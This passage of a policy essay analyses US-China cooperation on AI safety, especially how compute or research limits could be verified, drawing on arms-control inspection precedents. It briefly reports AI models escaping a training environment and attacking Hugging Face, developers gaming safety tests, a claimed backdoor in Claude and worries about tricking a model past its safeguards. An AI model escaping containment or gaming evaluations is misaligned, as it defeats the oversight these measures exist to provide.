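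By the time a foreign laboratory finds that a model can help design a pathogen, thousands of people may have copied it, and nobody can recall those copies. Borders also do little to contain open models. Loke and Casper note that China bans Hugging Face's site, yet Chinese companies produced 41% of the models that people download from it.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that the United States require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to confirm that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before they host it. China might adopt a similar system. Each government would enforce the rule on companies in its own territory, so neither would have to inspect anything abroad. A determined criminal could still find a copy elsewhere, but a developer that wanted foreign customers would have to make its models pass. Of the candidate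 commitments, this one seems likely to change the most behaviour while requiring the least trust.

Amodei's proposed ban on making biological weapons with AI would add less, because both countries have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids making them by any means.

### Shared safety tests

Both governments could begin common tests sooner than anything else on Altman's page, because a country gains from a better test whatever its rival does with it. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest exchanging methods for testing whether a model can assist cyberattacks or help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether it might fail badly when it runs critical infrastructure.

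Some tests are risky to share because knowing how to measure a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan (2026) offers a rule of thumb in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. A country would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Sharing a test is much easier than ensuring that companies use it. A Bloomberg column republished in Jewish World Review reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year. Outsiders can run the tests on open models, but for closed ones they depend on the company, which could test a weaker version than the one it uses or train the model on the test questions.

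Tests at release also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a training environment. To catch such problems, somebody has to examine models while they are still inside the company. And if failing a test means development must stop, a company has a strong reason to cheat.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would avoid mutual promises for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI, regardless of what the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The two governments would share warnings of new threats and ways to test for them, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

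Because the talks would involve no promises, neither side could break one. Sheehan thinks they would still tell each side something, since a government that hears nothing about the other's safeguards will assume there are none. American officials need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but over several technical meetings they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology, which is easier to judge than its intentions.

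Whether the two governments can agree on such commitments depends on who attends the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva session, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Sheehan argues that Washington should walk away if China offers safety work only in exchange for chips, because a government that agrees to the work half-heartedly, as a concession, will do it badly.

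Sheehan's approach would probably produce some safety work that would not otherwise happen, but it leaves out precautions that are worthwhile only if both countries take them. Suppose each country would lose 40 points in a disaster, and can give up 3 points to take a precaution that cuts the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. A country acting alone would give up 3 points to save an expected 2, so it won't take the precaution. If both countries act, the chance falls by 10 percentage points, and each gives up 3 points to save an expected 4. Both would be better off, but self-interest alone will not lead them to act. Sheehan concedes that parallel work might well not be enough.

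### Do easy promises change anything?

An obvious objection is that a country willing to keep a promise without being watched would probably have behaved the same way without promising. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states comply so well with treaties partly because most treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Manoj Harjani applied this argument to AI when he told Lim and Kok that the incident channel is a confidence-building measure within easy reach, but that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change".

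He is surely right about competition. But Sun's case for the channel rests on the risk that an accident turns into a conflict, and there is a good precedent for reducing that risk.

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two navies agreed to exchange information about incidents and to meet every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control".

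The agreement needed no inspectors, because the captain of one ship could see what the other was doing. Each navy stood to lose ships and sailors in a collision. Naval officers, who understood the problem, handled complaints among themselves and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured most other relations. The agreement made the rivalry safer, but it put no limit on either fleet, and the naval arms race continued. At most, an AI incident channel could do about the same.

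The American and Chinese armed forces have tried something similar with less success. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, and three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. They agreed on rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014, but in 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. The Soviet and American navies had come to see collisions as a pure loss, but China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and dangerous flying is a way of discouraging them.

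A runaway model looks like a loss for everyone, but computer intrusions in general can serve a government's interests. The United States and China spy on each other's networks and may prefer to leave some doubt about who did what, so each has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

Hotlines between the two countries have an even worse record. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a line between their presidents in 1998. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from Bill Clinton. In 2001, after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats struggled for hours to get an answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had on occasion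 rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Some of these silences look deliberate. Beijing can show anger by refusing to talk, and lower officials may not dare to answer before the leadership settles on a position. Few commitments are simpler or more rational than answering the telephone, yet China has repeatedly seen an advantage in not doing it. An AI incident could spread in hours, far less time than Clinton had to wait.

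Sun's contacts and incident classes could help with this if the people on duty have authority to reply without asking a minister. Practice would help too. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, so each side knew somebody was at the other end. If the AI channel stays a personal line between two senior economic officials, it will probably fail the way its predecessors did.

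### Where self-interest runs out

If a government learned for certain that its rival had broken a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, it would most likely still keep its own. The same is true of a promise to explain accidents that the other side might mistake for attacks. But if the rival had broken an agreement to limit training compute, the government would want to restart its own large training runs at once.

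A training limit is not self-enforcing, because it stops each country from doing something it would like to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. They make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other. The words "before anyone proceeds" on Altman's page imply a similar restraint. Developers can easily follow a rule to test their models, but a country could lose its lead if they also had to stop when the tests went badly.

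A limit on automated AI research, where AI systems do the work of improving AI, would be even harder to police from outside. A large training run needs many chips working together, but research agents could share a data centre with ordinary paying customers. The clearest evidence of what they were doing would be in the company's own records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* therefore suggests giving inspectors read-only access to companies' internal logs and messages, and letting them work alongside staff.

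## What each side fears inspectors would learn

An inspector who could read a company's logs and internal messages would learn much more than whether the company was keeping to a limit. The inspector might learn about a new method, an important customer and a weakness in the company's security from one message about a training run. Each government would want to know what else the rival's inspectors were learning.

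### What an inspector could see

| What the inspector sees | What the rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, remove its safeguards and study its weaknesses |
| Training methods | Build a comparable model sooner and with less compute |
| Training data | Copy the useful parts, or use the rest as evidence for sanctions |
| Customers and their requests | Find out which agencies and firms depend on the model, and for what |
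| Military work | Learn what the armed forces use AI for and where it fails them |
| Security flaws | Break into the company later, or attack software with flaws the model has found |

The weights are the most valuable item in the table, but they are fairly easy to protect because an inspector seldom needs a copy and the file is far too large to memorise. Methods are harder to protect. An inspector who learns which changes to training worked and which failed could save a rival company months of experiments, and a search at the exit would not detect that knowledge. Such secrets may leak anyway, but few companies would want to increase the risk.

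Most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so an American inspector would usually learn nothing new from seeing them. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic or OpenAI would be close to weights that almost nobody outside the company has. For a Chinese company, the training data could be more dangerous to reveal. If it contained answers copied from an American model, Washington could use that to justify sanctions. An American inspector could also note which chips the company used and ask who sold them, which would help the United States enforce its export controls.

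An inspector could learn something about either country's military programme without entering a military base, because both militaries look to commercial companies for technology. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of who governs AI in each country, describes teams from China's armed forces in cities such as Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

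Beijing also has political secrets to protect. Chinese AI services must follow state rules on content, so inspectors who read a company's logs could learn which subjects its models avoid and what officials had told it to block.

### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of fear is the real reason rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat. But a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting in enough inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman think the obstacle is what else those inspectors would see.

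In one model of arms control, one country might arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be discovered and therefore isn't worthwhile. It must also be secure, meaning that the watching country doesn't learn so much that it would rather break the deal and use the information. Even an honest country has reason to refuse inspectors if it fears that its rival will use what they learn to restart the race from a better position.

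Suppose that openness runs from 0, where the rival watches only from outside, to 100, where its inspectors see everything.

| Openness | 0 to 30 | 30 to 60 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild trade-off | Safe, but cheating stays hidden | Safe, and cheating shows | Cheating shows, but unsafe |
| Severe trade-off | Safe, but cheating stays hidden | Unsafe, and cheating stays hidden | Cheating shows, but unsafe |

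In the first row, the two countries can settle on any level between 30 and 60. In the second row, no level is acceptable to both. Sometimes they don't need inspectors, because spies and national technical means (satellites and other technology for watching from outside) are enough to expose cheating. Most Cold War agreements worked this way.

The minimum level of openness depends on how quickly cheating could succeed. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G how much better success is than getting caught and punished. Let τ be the chance that the watching country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that the deal creates, which is also the most the watching country could offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discounting of later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when

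[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With G = 100, S = 10 and k = 1, a secret effort with a 5% chance of success in each period requires a detection chance of at least 37%. If the chance of success doubles to 10%, the detection chance must be at least 89%. Faster AI research would raise the chance of success, so inspectors would have to look more closely, even though close inspection would be no safer for the company than before.

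Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the watching country no worse off than it would be without a deal, and both countries would save what they would have spent on the race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. The proof is only mildly encouraging for AI, though, because it assumes that the watching country notices a violation at once. If inspectors needed three months to understand a suspicious training run, the cheater would have a head start.

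Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that had concealed the weapons. That office also protected him from assassins, and he had reason to fear inspectors because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If an AI company refused inspectors access to part of a site, it would be similarly unclear whether it was hiding a forbidden project or only protecting a trade secret.

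### Where AI falls

The trade-off is severe when the restricted activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for something innocent, because inspectors then have to look everywhere. It is also severe when unrelated secrets are kept in the same place as that activity, or "colocated", as Coe and Vaynman call it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Inspections might have solved this, but Britain didn't want France to find out how low British stocks of war material had fallen.

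A very large AI training run resembles a battleship, because it needs a big data centre and can take months. The finished model is more like an aircraft, but its civilian and military uses are even harder to separate. An airliner needs some conversion before it can drop bombs, whereas the same model weights can answer a shop's customers and look for holes in a power company's network without any change. Inspecting the weights would not show which job they were for, and neither would inspecting the training methods, because a technique that makes a model better at debugging software generally makes it better at attacking software too.

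*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the prospects for agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is built into both the armed forces and the economy. Both factors make agreement on frontier AI difficult. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need extensive access. Because companies and armies both depend on the technology, that access would reveal a great deal about each.

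An agreement could avoid the first problem by limiting a technology regardless of its purpose. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, and would then not have needed to tell civilian lorries from army trucks. The economic cost would have been absurd. A cap on the compute used in any training run would work the same way with less economic harm. Inspectors would measure how much compute a company used for training and would not have to ask why. A loose cap would also need less scrutiny than a complete ban, because a small violation would change the balance of power less.

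Inspecting AI companies without exposing military secrets has become harder. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security. That described most AI companies reasonably well a few years ago, but it no longer fits those with contracts for classified work. A company could move its military projects to a separate building that inspectors may not enter. This would protect the secrets, but the building would also be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

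The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets looks fairly mild for a cap on training compute but severe for a limit on automated AI research, where the records that could expose a violation also contain the most valuable methods.

### Why Washington distrusts Chinese inspectors

American officials believe Chinese companies already copy whatever they can get by asking American models questions, so the officials have reason to expect Chinese inspectors to copy whatever they see.

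In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said they had been victims of distillation. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of trying to extract the abilities of Anthropic's Fable model.

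In their advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly spread their requests across many providers so that none would notice the pattern, and used resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), they also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

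China rejected all of this the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the advisory contained no evidence and report the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

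The public evidence is one-sided, since the figures come from companies that compete with the accused. But in its denial, the commerce ministry describes distillation as a neutral practice that developers everywhere use, which defends the conduct more than it disputes that it happened. The dispute seems to be partly about whether training a model on the answers of a competitor's model is theft.

The advisory's most damaging claim for inspection is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government that used treaty inspectors to steal would risk losing the treaty, while a company that breaks a website's terms of use risks only its account, so inspectors should be more careful than distillers. But American officials who think Beijing knew and did nothing are unlikely to be reassured.

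### Why Beijing distrusts American ones

Chinese officials suspect that safety rules are a pretext for keeping China behind, and they read Amodei's call for a slowdown the same way. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

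American conduct has given this suspicion some support. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 out of concern that adversaries could trick it into ignoring its safeguards, according to the Asia Society study. The safety concern may have been sincere, but the order did shut out Chinese users. Three months later Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

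Some of the suspicion is about spying. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Chinese officials have similar fears about American chips. Whether or not the backdoor was real, a company that bans an American chatbot would probably not want to give an American inspector access to its servers.

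Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. According to the Asia Society, Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over technology, while Beijing sees the American companies' close work with their government as proof that they have joined the national-security state.

### Why neither would accept the other's regulator

The two governments could avoid sending inspectors abroad if each accepted the findings of the other's domestic regulator, but at present neither has much reason to trust them.

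The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other American body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release. Its independence is also weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily.

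The stronger American reviews are secret. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it, and security agencies test its hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). These reviews are also voluntary. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but chose not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Fortune (2026) reported. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If American advocacy groups can't read the rules, Chinese officials certainly can't confirm that anyone is following them. They would also notice that the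 NSA, which helps run the tests, spies on China.

The White House accord of 29 September looks more promising because it involves outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

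The accord is not legally binding, though the White House has considered making it so. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The auditors might become quite good at finding problems that a company wants to fix, but they would be checking promises made to Washington and would have no duty to tell Beijing anything.

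China's regulators have more power. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments, and its registration system is the main hurdle for generative AI services. CAISI has nothing comparable. But the CAC's main expertise is in controlling information. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the agency answers to a party commission whose members include Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi.

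Other ministries do parts of the job. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets technical standards, but it also promotes the industry it would be checking. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security rules, and the Ministry of State Security is an intelligence service. The Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority over them. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and says Washington has one too.

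Giving testers more staff and legal powers would help both governments catch companies that deceived them. Beijing dealt with similar deception in the 2010s, when local officials under-reported air pollution to protect their factories until the central government sent its own inspection teams. But a stronger regulator would do little against a government that broke the agreement itself. If Beijing ordered a secret training run, the CAC would presumably help conceal it, and American agencies would face the same pressure if the White House gave such an order.

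### Four possible inspectors

| Inspector | Access | Credibility with the rival | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home regulator | Potentially the widest | Low | Low |
| Rival's officials | Probably the narrowest | High, if they see enough | High |
| Joint team | Whatever both governments agree to open | Fairly high | High, but easier to supervise |
| International body | Set by the agreement | Depends on its staff and reputation | Moderate |

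A country's own regulator can see things that no foreign inspector will. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that during the new 30-day reviews, high-security facilities would hold the models and log all access. Inspectors like these could find most violations by a company, but the rival government would have no reason to believe them when they reported finding none.

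The rival's own officials would be more convincing, because their government would be relying on its own people. But a company would also try hardest to keep them away from anything sensitive. Choosing them would be awkward because some of the best judges of whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous work for intelligence agencies, which is why the Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the early talks. Sending testers from CAISI would be less provocative, but China has no equivalent agency. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, though some of its members test models.

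On a joint team, home officials could watch what the visitors looked at and object on the spot, while the visitors could see the evidence themselves instead of relying on a summary. Visitors who came to understand a training method could still pass it on, but they would find it harder to plant a device or copy a file. The two countries' inspectors would need to have worked together beforehand, and so far American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

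An international body could in theory avoid the trade-off, because its inspectors would see everything but tell the rival only whether the company had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both governments trust the body to be impartial and keep secrets. The United States reportedly used the UN inspection commission in Iraq to spy, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust such a body.

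The two governments also disagree about who should run such a body. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists the UN's role in overseeing AI among the two countries' main differences. China prefers to work through the UN and a new organisation based in Shanghai, while the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Even a tester from a friendly country can have trouble getting access to a company's models. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

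A joint team looks like the best of the four options for a cap on compute, because its members could check quantities without studying methods. None of the four seems acceptable yet for a limit on automated research, because the inspectors credible to the rival would have to see too much.

Changing what inspectors measure may help more than changing who inspects. In the 1980s the United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

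Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. They had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not shift the balance of power. AI companies probably also have some secrets that are merely embarrassing. Before negotiating, each government could ask its own companies which secrets would help a rival, and have its own experts check the answers.

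## Earlier inspections of rival states' companies and secret sites

Rival governments have made several agreements, including the 1987 missile treaty, that let each other's inspectors into sites that held military or commercial secrets, or at least up to the gates. The United States has inspected companies in China for about two decades and was still doing so in the autumn of 2026. None of these arrangements required the two sides to trust each other, but some worked much better than others.

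### Missile factories in Votkinsk and Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors could also visit declared missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

Compliance with the treaty was hard to verify at a factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from outside, and the missiles left the factory in closed canisters, so a shipment of SS-25s could have hidden an SS-20. To rule this out, up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched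 its gates day and night.

American inspectors could check for banned missiles without seeing the Soviet workshops. They could measure any vehicle big enough to hold one, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. Later they had an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which imaged only part of each missile. In March 1990, while the two governments were still arguing over how to operate it, the Soviets sent three missiles out of the gate without letting the Americans scan them. Negotiators soon settled the procedure, and the monitoring continued.

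The United States had no comparable factory, so the treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of a former production site. The two sides chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Soviet inspectors moved into flats in a nearby suburb. Hercules still did other missile work at the plant, but the inspectors stayed outside and could examine only loads large enough to contain a Pershing stage. They had little to discover. Their presence probably mattered more because it let Soviet leaders accept American inspectors at Votkinsk without seeming to submit to one-sided inspection.

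Both governments had a strong reason to accept these inspections. The Pershing IIs in West Germany could have reached the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and the SS-20s threatened the capitals of western Europe. Hercules depended on Pentagon contracts, so it could hardly object.

The right to inspect expired in May 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence officials later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s, and the United States left the treaty over it in 2019. Longer monitoring at Votkinsk would probably not have caught that missile, because a different company developed it elsewhere.

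### Chemical plants and managed access

Chemicals are harder to police than missiles because ordinary industry uses so many of them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an international body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore routinely inspects private factories. Companies declare how much they make or use of listed chemicals. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

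The treaty gives inspectors more access where the chemicals are more dangerous. At a plant that handles the riskier chemicals with commercial uses, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay for four days. For more common chemicals, they give five days' notice and may stay for one day. They compare the company's declaration with its records and equipment, and check that it isn't making anything on the treaty's list of weapons. A government can also reject individual inspectors on the OPCW's list in advance, which gives it some protection against known spies.

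The convention is a useful precedent largely because of its rules on managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. A host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to showing whether listed chemicals are present. The inspectors' own instrument can be set to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hide everything else, so they can check a plant without learning its recipe. But a host that conceals something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. It might, for instance, let a single inspector into a room closed to the rest of the team.

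These rules were written mainly for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. In almost 30 years no member has requested one. Several countries have rehearsed such inspections, but nobody knows whether managed access would work if a government had something to hide.

The American chemical industry supported the convention. Its trade association had advised the negotiators and helped with trial inspections, so companies knew what they were agreeing to. They also stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, because members must restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that these losses could reach $600 million a year.

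Congress nevertheless attached conditions when it wrote the convention into American law in 1998. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Inspectors' samples may not leave the United States for analysis, though the treaty relies on outside laboratories to settle doubtful results. Officials need a warrant to inspect a company that does not consent. A company whose trade secrets leak can sue the US government for compensation.

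The last two conditions helped make foreign inspectors acceptable under American law, and an AI agreement would probably need something similar. The first is a serious loophole because it lets the president refuse a challenge inspection, which the convention does not allow. Critics warned that other countries would copy it. For an AI agreement, Beijing would therefore have to read the American implementing law as closely as the treaty.

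The OPCW still carries out routine inspections of the chemical industry, and in July 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. The worst violations happened outside the inspected industry. Syria kept some of its weapons after claiming to have given them all up, and the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 came from a programme that Russia had never declared.

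### The biological protocol that failed

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspectors. By 2001 they had a draft of more than 200 pages. It would require governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Small teams would visit some of these at random, with two weeks' notice, for up to two days, and the host would decide how much to show them. Inspectors would have stronger powers if one member accused another of a violation.

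On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. He said the draft would do little to deter cheating and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Both complaints can be true where the trade-off between transparency and security is severe. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a competent crew can sterilise it before a visitor arrives. Inspectors would therefore have had to look very closely to find anything.

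The main trade group for American drug companies opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions. Many of its members' products came from microbes that the companies had spent years improving. A thief could steal the most valuable thing in the factory by taking out a few living cells on a swab and growing more.

The nearest precedent for Chinese officials inspecting Anthropic is a Russian team's visit to Pfizer, and it is discouraging. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, after Russia admitted to the secret Soviet weapons programme. Early in 1994 a Russian team toured Pfizer plants in the United States. The army had built one of them, at Vigo in Indiana, to fill anthrax bombs during the Second World War, so the visitors had an obvious reason to question its use. The visits resolved nothing. Russia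 refused to open its military laboratories, the arrangement collapsed, and Pfizer's experience strengthened the industry's dislike of inspections.

Industry opposition was probably not decisive, though. British practice visits to drug and vaccine plants had suggested that managed access could protect commercial secrets. The Bush administration generally disliked treaties of this sort, and it also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been building a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce biological agents, to study the threat. The government said this work was defensive and legal, but explaining it to a visiting inspector would have been uncomfortable.

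### Checking exported technology in China

When American companies sell sensitive goods abroad, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may send an official to see where the goods ended up, a visit it calls an end-use check. In China, these checks take place under an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. Chinese commerce ministry officials arrange the visits and accompany the American official, who is there to see a particular machine or shipment, confirm that the buyer is a genuine business and ask how it uses the goods. The check does not cover the rest of the company, which limits what the official can learn. Chinese officials do not make matching visits to American buyers.

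Beijing could delay a check indefinitely without refusing it, and American officials complained that visits had almost stopped during the pandemic. In October 2022 BIS introduced penalties for delay. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS will generally start to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers take extra precautions, according to a law-firm alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. After another 60 days, BIS moves the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. The legal ground for this second step is "a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" (Federal Register, 2022).

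BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory chipmaker YMTC. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60-day period started immediately for organisations already on the list. Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of enforcement, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the purpose was to prevent the diversion of American technology. The rule punishes a company for its government's actions. This is hard on a company that is willing to be inspected, but it also gives that company a reason to press its government to let the inspectors in.

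Chinese cooperation improved within weeks. At the first deadline, in December, BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after confirming that they were legitimate. It also moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had not cooperated, and these were the first designations under the new rule, according to LexBlog. China had more reason to cooperate because many of its companies still depended on American supplies, whereas Russia was already under severe sanctions after invading Ukraine and had little more to lose. Each new American restriction on chips weakens this kind of threat, because it leaves Washington with less to withhold.

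In the same month, Washington put YMTC on the Entity List even though the company had cooperated, because it thought YMTC might pass goods to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese firms already on the list. If Chinese companies conclude that inspection doesn't affect whether they are blacklisted, they will have less reason to ask for it.

Inspectors can also be fooled during a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment from this year that accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators set out dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers for the inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

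Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. They also note that inspectors can confirm the right chips are in a building only if they know which chips should be there. American export files show what a company has received over time, which may differ from what it has now. They consider on-site inspection effective but too laborious for an agency as small as BIS to use routinely.

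### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

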